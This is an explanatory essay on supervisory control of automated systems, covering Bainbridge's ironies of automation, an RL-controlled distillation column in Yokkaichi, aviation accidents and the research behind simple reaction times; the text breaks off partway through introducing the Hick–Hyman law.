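# Human reaction time and the supervision of automated systems: why operators become reconfigurers

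## What supervising an automated system involves

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when necessary. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do operators of power stations and chemical plants. The idea took shape in the 1960s, when the engineer Thomas Sheridan studied how people on the ground could control a distant spacecraft. Radio signals took too long to arrive for people to steer from moment to moment, so Sheridan proposed giving part of the control to onboard computers while people set the goals. Engineers have since divided the work the same way in systems with no signal delay, usually assuming that the person can step back in when the machine fails. Real interventions take seconds to minutes, much longer than the often-quoted human reaction time of about 215 milliseconds, which measures how quickly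 a person presses a button at an expected signal.

A new control system changed the operators' job at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. One distillation column used to need constant human attention. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Automatic controllers already ran much of the process, but they could not handle this part, partly because the weather kept changing the column's behaviour. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer interview from Yokogawa, which supplied the new system, plant staff recalled the heavy workload of thinking through how each valve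 movement would affect the level and stepping in again whenever something disturbed the column.

The two companies gave a computer control of the valves in steps. They trained a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, on a simulation of the column. For six months the program only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. Then, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it controlled the valves itself for 840 hours, and nobody had to take over. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after a field test of almost a year. By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years. Yoshiro Sakura, who manages the production technology department at ENEOS Materials, says it uses about 40% less steam than manual control. These figures all come from the supplier or from coverage that it sponsored, so they probably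 show the system at its best.

The operators still watch as a program moves the valves, and they can switch it off and go back to conventional control. During the 35-day run, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to stop the program, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the authority to stop it but no way to tell whether an unfamiliar valve movement was sensible or a fault.

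### The control loop

The operators' old routine was a control loop of sensing, comparing and acting. Murrill's engineering textbook, *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory*, gives the standard vocabulary. The liquid level is the controlled variable, the valve setting is the manipulated variable, and a cold night or a change in the raw material is a disturbance. The desired level is the set point. Under manual control, the set point is "in the operator's mind", and the operator reads the gauge, compares the reading with the set point, and turns the valve. An automatic controller goes through the same steps with a sensor, a calculation and a motor.

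The most common calculation is short enough to write out. Let *r* be the set point and *y* the measured level, so that the error is *e* = *r* − *y*. The controller then sends the valve a command *u*:

*u* = K₁·*e* + K₂·∫*e* d*t* + K₃·d*e*/d*t*

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a textbook on feedback, describes the PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term corrects in proportion to the error. The integral term adds up past error and keeps correcting until no error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which amounts to a forecast. This design is convenient because the controller only needs to measure the result, so nobody needs to know in advance what will disturb the process.

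Once such a controller is running, a person can change *r* or the three constants, or turn the controller off. The person no longer chooses *u*. Murrill calls choosing set points the supervisory or management function, which companies often leave to the human operator, though he adds that computers have begun to take over parts of it.

The US Committee on Human Factors, which held a workshop on supervisory control in February 1983, based its definition of the term on this change. In the strict sense, people exercise supervisory control when they set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. In the committee's looser sense, the computer expands a short command into many detailed actions without checking their results. Supervisors may be unable to tell which kind of system they have, because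 everything they see and do passes through the computer.

A supervisor also loses a source of information. Someone turning a valve or a steering wheel knows what command they have just given, because they decided on it and felt their hand move, while someone watching sees only the target and the result. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024), in *Embodied Supervision*, calculated the effect of this loss in a simple system whose output builds up gradually from the command, so that the command changes before the output has moved far. If the controller sets the command *u* to roughly K·(*r* − *y*), where *r* is the goal and *y* is the output, an observer who knows *u* can estimate the goal as *y* + *u*/K, but one who doesn't has to assume that the output is already close to the goal. In simulation, knowing the command reduced the estimate's error by about 30%.

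The same researchers then tried it on ten people, who watched a cursor and had to say which of three moving targets a hidden operator was following. Using their eyes alone, they were right 86.6% of the time and lagged 0.61 seconds behind each switch of target. With a hand resting on a joystick that moved with the operator's own, they were right 88.3% of the time and lagged 0.49 seconds. When they could see the joystick move but not feel it, they were right 84.7% of the time. The only significant difference in accuracy was between feeling the joystick and seeing it move, so the experiment gives the theory modest support at best. It does fit an observation from real control rooms. *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) notes that some operators preferred older and less automatic equipment, even with poorer displays, because it let them feel that they were controlling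 the process itself. With the newer systems, they felt that they were only moving the indicators on the instruments.

### What the supervisor does

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) divided the work left to the operator into two tasks, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the work more finely, into six functions. The table applies them to the Yokkaichi column.

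| Function | What it means at the column | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Deciding how steady the level should be and how much steam to save | Before start-up, and when goals change |
| Programming | Training the control program, setting its limits, installing a new version | Occasionally, for example after a maintenance shutdown |
| Monitoring | Checking that the level stays within 5% of its target | Throughout operation |
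| Diagnosing | Working out whether an odd valve movement is a fault | When something looks wrong |
| Intervening | Stopping the program and returning to conventional control | Rarely; never during the 35-day run |
| Learning | Picking up new ways to use the valves by watching the program | Over months |

Several people can share these tasks. At Yokkaichi the engineers did most of the programming, while the operators did the monitoring and had the power to intervene. Other industries divide the tasks differently. In a nuclear power station, the Committee on Human Factors noted, an extreme fault triggers the emergency systems electronically, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators manage less threatening failures from start to finish.

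Monitoring is the only function on the list that goes on all the time, though it consists of separate looks at separate instruments. The committee called the supervisor's behaviour "intermittent more than continuous". It worked with a five-step version of the list and arranged the steps in loops of different lengths. In the shortest loop, which is within monitoring, the supervisor watches, makes a small adjustment and watches again. A longer loop leads from an intervention back to new instructions for the computer, and the longest leads from experience back to planning.

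Moray described normal supervision as a search task. The supervisor scans many readings, each with a set point and a tolerance, and does almost nothing as long as they all stay within bounds. Because people can read only one instrument accurately at a time, they have to decide how often to look at each. According to sampling theory, a signal that fluctuates no faster than W times a second needs 2W looks a second, so readings that fluctuate faster need more frequent looks. In an experiment from the 1960s that Moray reviewed, people watching four meters came close to this rule after several hours of practice, apparently without being aware of it. Other experiments did not find the same pattern. In one of Moray's own, people settled into looking at fixed intervals.

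When the supervisor finds something abnormal, he stops searching and, in Moray's account, must become an active controller again. A pilot whose autopilot has failed goes from managing the flight to handling the stick and throttle. An operator at Yokkaichi who stops the program returns to a job that used to require a decision every 15 minutes, and may have to start in the middle of a disturbance.

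### How much of the task the machine takes over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, start from the point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". How it changes the activity depends on which part of the task the machine has taken. Their model divides a task into four stages, and a hospital can automate any of them:

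- Gathering information: a bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate goes out of range.
- Analysing it: software combines the symptoms into a probable diagnosis.
- Choosing an action: software recommends a drug and a dose.
- Carrying it out: a pump delivers the drug.

The machine can also have more or less authority within a stage. In choosing an action, for instance, a computer might list the options, suggest one, act on its choice unless a person vetoes it in time, or act without asking anyone. The degree of automation rises when the machine covers more stages or later ones, and when it has more authority within a stage. There is no unit for this degree, so systems can only be ranked, and some pairs cannot be ranked at all, such as a system with full authority over diagnosis and another with slight authority over treatment.

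Yokkaichi moved up the scale in two steps. During the six-month trial, the program chose valve settings, but a person approved each one and typed it in. After January 2022, the program set the valves itself. Such steps tend to improve routine performance but make failures harder for people to handle.

Some researchers doubt that the scheme describes real work well. In a published exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with David Kaber that models based on human information processing may not capture what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what observers find there. The four stages are still a convenient way to describe what a machine does, but it is much riskier to use them to predict how an operator will behave in a particular control room.

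### Knowing the state of the process

A supervisor can intervene sensibly only with what researchers call situation awareness. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. That definition has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose the liquid in the column starts to rise. An operator at the first level sees that the reading is 3% above target. At the second, he realises that the column is getting less heat than usual because the night is cold. At the third, he expects the liquid level to leave its permitted band within ten minutes unless the valves move. The third level matters most for control. Moray cites an earlier argument that operators need to know a system's present state mainly to predict what it will do next.

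Someone who works the valves by hand picks up much of this knowledge along the way, since each adjustment also shows how the column responds, but someone who only watches has to gather it deliberately. The usual terms describe a person as *in the loop* when the process cannot act without them, *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when the person neither controls the process nor follows it closely enough to know its state. The Yokkaichi operators were in the loop when they worked the valves, and also during the six-month trial, because no recommendation took effect until one of them entered it. Since then they have been on the loop.

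A plant's procedures can specify that an operator is "in the loop" or "on the loop". Anyone whose official job is to watch can also end up out of the loop, though nobody plans for this. A working stop button is little help to an operator who doesn't know what the column has been doing for the past hour.

The value of a human supervisor therefore depends on whether they can respond in time to prevent the damage and whether they will still know what to do. The second concern grows the longer a system runs well. For example, an operator who joined the Yokkaichi plant after 2022 may never have balanced those two valves by hand.

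## How automation turns operators into reconfigurers

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how operators end up with the job of watching a program and occasionally changing its settings, which few designers set out to create. The paper deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industries. By an irony, Bainbridge meant a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people would expect. Her central irony is that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

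### What designers leave to people

Designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of trouble in running a plant. She gave no figures, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Designers also can't remove the operator completely, because they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks, which nobody chose to suit a person or to fit together, and may get little help with them.

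Something similar happened to airline pilots. Manufacturers automated cockpits to reduce workload, make flying more accurate and let wide-bodied airliners fly without a flight engineer, according to FlightGlobal. NASA called the resulting change in the pilot's role "inadvertent". One of its researchers, Kathy Abbott, said pilots' tasks were now often disjointed and hard to integrate.

*Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) reports that companies still often define an automation project as a copy of one isolated manual operation, without rethinking the work around it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) argues that automating whatever can be automated is a poor rule and may even harm people's ability to respond. It singles out the case where someone becomes a passive monitor but society still holds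 them responsible for the outcome.

There are reasons to keep an operator, even though removing the operator would avoid the problem. A National Academies volume on air traffic control argues that engineers will probably never build a complex system that cannot fail, and that automation is especially bad at detecting its own failures and deciding how to respond. Bainbridge wrote that automating some phases of operation may cost more than the product is worth, and that the public may not accept a dangerous system with no human in it.

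### Why taking over is hard

In studies that Bainbridge cited, experienced process operators moved a plant's output from one steady level to another quickly and smoothly, with very few actions. When inexperienced operators tried, the output swung back and forth around the target.

Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may therefore perform like a beginner. If he takes over and the output starts to swing, he has to work out whether a fault in the plant or his own corrections are the cause, and correcting his own mistakes adds to his workload. He probably had to take over because the plant was already in an unusual state, which requires more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but he is likely to have less skill and more work.

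The operator also needs to understand the process well enough to devise a response that nobody has planned. People gain this understanding by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily when they seldom use it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because without practical exercises trainees understand little of the theory and soon forget it. The first people to supervise an automated plant have often run it by hand, so they already have the knowledge they need. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a plant could run well for many years after automation and become vulnerable only when its former manual operators retire.

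Even an expert needs time to learn what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act soon after an alarm has very little information.

Reliability makes these problems worse. Operators get regular practice in thinking about the process and controlling it when alarms are frequent, so a system that rarely requires intervention gives them almost none. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Written procedures can't replace this practice because they never cover every possibility. She observed that companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to provide intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

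### The impossible task

People cannot monitor a system closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to catch the rare faults, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some plants require operators to keep a written log so that they look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

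Her most serious objection would apply even to an operator who never lost concentration. It runs as follows:

1. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person can, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more accurately.
2. To check the decision as it happens, the operator would have to work it out again just as fast and just as well.
3. The operator cannot do that, which is why the company installed the computer.
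4. He can therefore judge only at what she called a "meta-level", by asking whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable overall.
5. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it has little reason to trust human judgement when the two disagree.

She concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". To see why, suppose the computer gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, the operator would get one in 50 wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Over 100,000 decisions, the operator will object to about 2,000 good ones and to 98 of the 100 bad ones, so about 95% of his objections will be mistaken. If he acts on all of them, the plant will run worse than it would without him, but if he always defers to the computer, his checking has no effect.

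The argument is strongest where checking a decision means making it again, but some results are much easier to check than to produce. An operator at Yokkaichi may not know the best position for a valve, but he can see whether the liquid level is within 5% of its target. The argument also depends on the operator having no information that the computer lacks. Someone who knows that a sensor froze last winter may have good reason to overrule a program that relies on it.

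Good readings can still mislead operators, because an automatic controller may hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Strauch, a former US accident investigator, describes such a case in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review that reuses Bainbridge's title. A Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines, and the uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections, so the course gave the pilots little sign of how much correction the aircraft needed. When the autopilot reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep spiralling dive. The pilots regained control and landed the damaged aircraft.

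### From checking to reconfiguring

An operator who can judge a controller only by its overall behaviour gains little by correcting a single action, because the controller will soon take another. He can instead give it a new goal, change its mode, tighten the limits on its actions, restart it or turn it off. These interventions make up most of the reconfigurer's job. "Reconfigurer" is a description rather than an established term, and engineers and psychologists usually call this person a supervisor or a systems manager.

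The size of modern plants has the same effect. Control systems in most oil refineries and petrochemical plants regulate thousands of temperatures, pressures and other variables at once, according to *Managing Abnormal Situations II* (1997). Operators can't control them all by hand, so even during a fault they have to do much of their work through the automation.

Operators can also give the machine only instructions that its designers have provided for. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe this limit with the mathematics of a finite automaton, an idealised machine with a fixed set of possible inputs *I*, outputs *O* and internal states *S*. Two rules determine everything it does:

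λ: *S* × *I* → *S* (the current state and the input determine the next state)

δ: *S* × *I* → *O* (the current state and the input determine the output)

If a person enters something outside *I*, neither rule applies, and the machine does nothing or returns to a default state. If the designer defined an input too loosely, the machine may enter a state nobody anticipated. Someone with a hand on a valve can try a slightly different position, but a reconfigurer must translate what he wants into one of the available commands. He must also know the machine's current state to predict what the command will do.

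Reconfiguring a system can become a job in itself. In a 1996 study by Cook and Woods, recounted by Hollnagel and Dekker, hospital staff had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart-bypass operations. Its standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window. The staff came to call this the "normal" screen.

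### How navigation became programming

Airline pilots used to navigate from one radio beacon to the next. A pilot tuned a receiver to the beacon's frequency, set the desired course on an instrument and steered to stay on it. On reaching the beacon, the pilot tuned in the next one, set a new course and turned. Pilots had to keep track of the aircraft's position because they had to set up the equipment again for every leg.

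Early navigation computers for light aircraft let pilots fly to points away from the beacons, but pilots had to calculate those points themselves. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, a pilot who reached the first waypoint selected the second, which was already in the computer's memory, and then started calculating the fifth to store in the first one's slot. Pilots spent a lot of time looking down, often in an aircraft without an autopilot. Handheld computers later did the calculations from a list of beacon coordinates, so the pilot only had to enter the start and end of the route.

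The flight management system in a modern airliner handles almost the whole task. According to a National Academies account, it has two computers that work independently and compare their results, and it provides route and vertical guidance and controls thrust. Before departure, the pilots enter the route as a sequence of waypoints, courses, altitudes and speeds. The system calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and detects when the aircraft reaches each waypoint. It then retunes the navigation equipment and begins the next leg.

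Pilots now reconfigure the computer, which reconfigures the radios. If nothing changes during the flight, the pilots can do most of their navigating at the gate. Standard procedure still requires them to check the system, for instance by comparing a new course with the chart. But the aircraft will follow its programmed route whether or not they check, whereas a pilot navigating by beacons would soon miss a turn if they stopped paying attention.

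When plans change in flight, pilots have to reprogram the system while the aircraft keeps moving. Strauch describes how the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in the mid-1990s lost track of their route while doing this. A controller cleared them to Cali, and the captain took this as permission to fly directly there. He reprogrammed the system to go straight to the beacon where the approach began. The system then deleted the waypoints in between, as its designers had intended, but the captain did not realise this. When the controller asked the crew to report passing one of those waypoints, neither pilot could find it in the system. They searched several times, then turned back towards Cali by hand and hit a mountain.

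Strauch thinks it is possible, even likely, that a crew in a less automated aircraft would have caught the error. Nobody can test that for this flight, but it is plausible because a pilot who had to tune in each beacon would have had to think about the missing points before flying past them.

### A demotion or a higher level of control

Bainbridge thought the new role could be a demotion. If operators lack the skill to take over, she wrote, their job is among the worst, because it is boring and carries great responsibility but gives them no chance to acquire or keep the skills that responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Skill also gives workers status, at work and outside it. When their job shrinks to monitoring, they may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status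 the work no longer justifies.

Others have noticed similar reactions. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) listed the captain's authority among the controversies about advanced aircraft. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) describe a laboratory experiment in which people felt they contributed too little when the automation was far more capable than they were. Such people may intervene more often than they need to. Vu's team reviewed 52 papers from a single journal to find out whether this and similar findings apply to office software, and they warn that research on cockpits and power stations cannot be carried over directly.

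Sheridan gave a more favourable account, in which people and machines do better together than either does alone. He compared the study of the supervisor's role to the study of management. But he also listed ways automation alienates workers, including deskilling, loss of control to central management and the feeling of not being productive.

Pilots' work gives this view some support. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener writes that automated cockpits require less physical effort but a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported on three years of research with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but less sure about automation's effect on their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

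More recent writing tends to describe the higher role as a plan or a prediction. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) describes an air traffic project whose researchers wanted to automate small decisions gradually so that people could concentrate on tactical and strategic ones. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) predicts a lasting profession of "workflow conductors", who know what various machines can do and combine them to complete complex work. The prediction comes from a mathematical model, which cannot show whether real workers would get such jobs or do them well.

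If automation moves people to a higher level of control, they should plan more when it takes over routine work. An early study by Johannsen and Rouse, which Bainbridge summarised, found that this depended on the situation. When something went wrong with the aircraft, pilots reported more planning with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. When the problem was in the conditions outside, they reported less, perhaps because the autopilot was already dealing with it.

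Automation does not have to make the job unpleasant. A study by Ekkers and colleagues, described in Bainbridge's paper, compared control systems with their operators' reports of health and achievement. Operators reported less stress and better health when the process was highly controllable, whether they controlled it by hand or through adequate automation. They reported a greater sense of achievement when their work also included a variety of activities. These are correlations from one preliminary study, but they suggest that operators care more about having control over the process than about controlling it by hand.

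A company can also give the higher-level work to someone else. At Yokkaichi it went mostly to the engineers, who gained a new means of control by taking over from operators who had known how to do a difficult task. Pilots who program their own route have a better claim to have been promoted, as long as they understand how the system will carry out their instructions. For an operator who may only watch and press stop, "demotion" is the more accurate word, even if the job is less tiring.

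### The ironies after four decades

Strauch compared Bainbridge's argument with later accidents and concluded that the ironies were still unresolved. In one accident, the captain of a cruise ship and his deputy had set the automatic navigation system for the wrong sea state. The ship began to wander from side to side, and alarms warned that it had reached its steering limit. To silence the alarms, the two men raised the limit, which let the rudder move further and made the problem worse. Then they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge.

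The mate did not know about the settings. When the turns grew larger, he switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when automation behaves strangely. His corrections produced bigger and bigger swings until the ship leaned 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were injured. Bainbridge had described almost exactly this kind of takeover. Reconfigurers also caused the original fault by entering the wrong settings, and the mate had to deal with the result.

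One of the ironies Strauch added is that automation can hide poor skills as well as weaken good ones. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying examinations and passed each on the second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches, so his weakness rarely showed. On the last flight, the autopilot followed the correct path, but the captain had to control the speed himself, and he let it fall too low to keep the aircraft in the air.

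Designers also add functions faster than training covers them. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that many pilots taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. The captain of the cruise ship was trying to learn the navigation system from the staff captain, who knew less about it than he believed. These gaps matter more as the job moves from handling the controls to choosing settings, because the reconfigurer must know what each setting does. *When AI agents misbehave* (Woods, 2025) extends the warning to AI agents, because people give more capable software more authority, so its misbehaviour has larger consequences.

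Accident reports are a biased sample because operators who take over successfully seldom appear in them. The reports show that Bainbridge's problems can cause disasters, but not how often operators overcome those problems. Meanwhile, flying has become much safer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were common in the United States, but when Strauch wrote in 2017, the country's last fatal accident involving a commercial jet had been in 2013. He credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, among other things.

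Her argument can still be right, because it concerns what happens when people have to step in, and better automation makes that rarer. Suppose a fleet once had 1,000 emergencies a year and its crews mishandled 2% of them, causing 20 accidents. If automation reduces the emergencies to 100 and out-of-practice crews mishandle 6% of them, there are six accidents. The fleet is much safer, although each emergency is three times as likely to end badly. Strauch expected this weakness to last as long as systems can fail in unforeseen ways and the public wants people in charge of them.

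Hollnagel and Dekker go further and argue that the usual remedies have ironies too. They say that human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, has treated people as unreliable machine parts since the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed dividing work according to what people and machines each do best. This division assumes that a machine can take over one task without changing the others. In practice, the tasks depend on one another, so automating one changes the rest.

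According to Hollnagel and Dekker, training, procedures, design and further automation are all meant to reduce variation in how people work. But designers can never fully imagine the conditions in which people will use a system, so people have to adapt to make it work at all. The hospital staff who rebuilt their display before every operation were adapting in this way. In an unusual situation, breaking a procedure can be safer than following it. Limiting people's freedom to adapt may therefore worsen the problem the limits were meant to solve. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers why they do things their own way and what hinders them.

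They credit Bainbridge with defining an irony as a solution that makes a problem worse. Her paper makes a weaker claim. It defines an irony as an unexpected opposite result and says automation "may expand" the problems with operators. She also recommended training, which they criticise. They give examples but don't count how often each remedy helps or harms, and one of their main examples, the Boeing 737 MAX, supports her recommendation. Before two fatal crashes of that aircraft, the manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training, and neither the pilots nor their airlines knew about the software that pushed the nose down. The pilots needed more training and, above all, needed to know that the software existed.

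## What the 215-millisecond figure measures

Psychologists call the 215-millisecond (ms) figure a simple reaction time, because the person expects one signal and has one response ready. It is a reasonable estimate for a healthy adult. Supervisors of automated systems rarely face such an easy task, because they seldom know when a signal will come or what they will have to do about it.

### Where the number comes from

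The figure traces back to Human Benchmark, a website where visitors click the mouse as soon as a red panel turns green. SparkFun's *reaction timer* poster, which the electronics company made for a push-button game, attributes "about 215 ms" to the team behind the site. *How Quick Are You?* (2017), a post for target shooters, also gives 215 ms as the site's median. O'Reilly's *Reaction Timer*, a chapter from a guide to hobby electronics, states the same number simply as a fact about the average human.

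No document shows that Human Benchmark published the figure first, and laboratories had reported similar values decades earlier. The site's figure has also changed. Blur Busters' *Input Lag and the Limits of Human Reflex, Part 1* puts the site's median at around 270 ms. The psychologist Russell Warne, in *What is a reaction time test?*, cites a median of 273 ms and a mean of 284 ms from more than 81 million clicks. Visitors may have become slower because more of them now use phones, but that is a guess.

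These scores include delays from the visitor's equipment. *A Wrist-Worn Multimodal Reaction Time Monitoring Device for Ecologically-Valid Cognitive Assessment* (2025) estimates that a laptop's screen and keyboard can together add up to 25 ms, and other computers add more. Concussion testing has the same problem, since many of the tests run on whatever computer is available, according to *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing*.

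SparkFun's game used a real light and button wired to a small circuit board instead of a screen. Nate Seidle, who designed the game, reported in *Reaction Timer* that his office averaged about 160 ms "after the morning coffee has kicked in". The test was informal and people could play as often as they liked, but the result shows how much the average depends on who takes the test and on what equipment.

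### A careful laboratory measurement

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tried to remove the delay that equipment adds to measured reaction times. They tested 1,469 people aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand. Each person pressed a mouse button whenever a black-and-white bull's-eye appeared. After 20 practice trials, each person responded to 120 bull's-eyes, which appeared 1 to 1.8 seconds apart. The test took about four minutes.

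The average was 231 ms. The researchers then measured the screen's delay with a light sensor (11 ms) and took the mouse apart to measure its delay in registering a click (6.8 ms). Subtracting both left 213 ms. This is very close to Human Benchmark's 215 ms, but partly by luck, since that figure still includes the delays. It is fairer to compare 215 ms with the uncorrected 231 ms.

Reaction time rose by about 0.55 ms per year of age, or roughly 26 ms between 18 and 65. Sex and education made no significant difference. When the team repeated the test on 189 people in California with identical equipment, the average was 238 ms, or 220 ms after correction.

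Other large studies have reported averages from 233 ms to almost 400 ms. Woods and colleagues could not fully explain this range, but they suspected the equipment, along with differences in the signal's brightness, its timing and the force needed to press the button. The average varied far more between studies than it did between young and older people in Rotorua.

### The dispute over the Victorians

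The correction for equipment bears on whether people's reactions have become slower. Between 1884 and 1893, the scientist Francis Galton recorded average reaction times of 181 to 189 ms. In 2013, Michael Woodley and two colleagues took the slower modern results as evidence that processing speed, and intelligence with it, had declined since then.

Woods and colleagues disagreed because modern computers add delays that Galton's mechanical apparatus did not, and because Galton seems to have kept only the fastest of each person's three attempts. If a person's times typically vary by about 50 ms, the best of three will be 35 to 43 ms faster than that person's average. Galton's subjects would then have averaged about 216 to 232 ms, slightly slower than the New Zealanders.

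Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015) replied in *The Victorians were still faster than us*, using four British samples of young adults. They accepted a correction that raised Galton's figure to 208.5 ms and subtracted equipment delays from the modern figures. The modern averages were still higher, at 225, 230.9 and 237.8 ms, which implied a slowing of 22.8 ms a century.

This trend is fragile. One of the modern averages was 300.8 ms before correction, and the correction was almost three times as large as the supposed slowing over a century. All three modern samples date from the 1980s, yet their averages differ by up to 12.8 ms, more than half of that slowing. The New Zealanders aged 18 to 31 averaged about 202 ms after correction, faster than Galton's adjusted figure, but the reply used only British data.

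In *Secular Slowing of Auditory Simple Reaction Time in Sweden (1959–1985)*, Madison, Woodley of Menie and Sänger (2016) ran their own tests on 7,081 Swedes to avoid comparing results from old and new apparatus. They concluded that reaction times to a sound had lengthened by 3 to 16 ms across 27 birth years. But the people born earliest were also the oldest when tested, so the result depends on how much slowing the researchers attributed to age, and whether reaction times have lengthened across generations remains an open question. Even the largest estimated slowing would make little difference to someone supervising a machine.

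### From the light to the button press

The time a signal takes to travel from the eye to the brain and out to the hand is only part of reaction time, though popular accounts often describe it as the whole. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* recounts how, in the mid-1800s, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of a nerve signal by stimulating a frog's nerve at two points and comparing how soon the leg muscle contracted. Human motor nerves carry signals at roughly 50 metres a second, so the metre or so from brain to finger takes about 20 ms.

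In a computer test, the full sequence runs as follows:

1. The screen draws the target. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second can take up to 17 ms to start.
2. The eye converts light into nerve signals, which pass to the visual areas at the back of the brain. In *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action*, electrodes on the scalp picked up the visual response about 100 to 115 ms after an image appeared.
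3. The brain registers the target and releases a response that the person has already prepared.
4. The command travels down the spinal cord and along the nerves of the arm.
5. The muscles build up force, the finger moves and the button closes. In the same experiment, people pressed a key about 265 ms after seeing an arrow.
6. The computer registers the press.

Woods and colleagues divided their 231 ms into two parts. They had timed the same people tapping a finger as fast as possible, and from this they estimated that pressing the button took about 100 ms. Subtracting this left 131 ms for detecting the target, or 120 ms without the screen's delay. Detection took equally long at every age, so the slowing with age came from the movement. The calculation assumes that people press a button as quickly in response to a target as when tapping freely, which may not be quite true.

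The end of the sequence is hard to time. In *How Can You Best Measure Reaction Times?*, Brenner and Smeets asked nine people to lift a finger when they heard a tone, and compared 182 ways of calculating when the response began. A simulated button gave the longest times, because the finger has to travel before a switch changes state. In half of the trials, the researchers laid a drinking straw just above the finger, which people had to avoid hitting. People lifted the finger more gently in these trials and reached the button's threshold 15 ms later, although the most reliable methods showed no consistent delay in starting to move.

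When a task gets harder, most of the extra time goes to processing in the brain. In *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing*, young elite table tennis players responded sooner to fast motion than to slow motion, but the muscular part of the response took the same time.

### Recognising a signal and choosing a response

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used differences of this kind in 1868 to time mental operations that nobody could observe directly. He compared three tasks, which would look like this in a control room:

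| Task | What the operator must do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | Press the button when the only light comes on | Nothing beyond detecting and responding |
| Recognition reaction | Press for a red light but ignore an amber one | Telling the signals apart |
| Choice reaction | Press one button for red and another for amber | Telling them apart and selecting a response |

Simple reactions are the fastest, followed by recognition reactions and then choice reactions. BioNumbers' *Reaction time*, an entry in a Harvard database, gives averages of 220 ms for simple reactions and 384 ms for recognition reactions, which the psychologist Donald Laming published in 1968. Subtracting the first from the second, as in Donders's method, gives 164 ms for recognising the signal. In a later experiment by Miller and Low, cited in the same entry, preparing and making the movement took equally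 long in all three tasks, which supports attributing the difference to processing. But the subtraction is valid only if adding one operation leaves the others unchanged, and people may well prepare a response less fully when they don't know whether they will need it.

When people have to choose between responses, ageing slows both the choice and the movement. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) found this in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, in which people pressed one mouse button for a target letter and the other for letters that differed from it in colour, shape or both.

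Choice reaction time also grows with the number of possible signals. In 1952, the psychologist W. E. Hick found that it rises with the logarithm of that number, and Ray Hyman extended the work a year later. The Hick–Hyman law is usually written:

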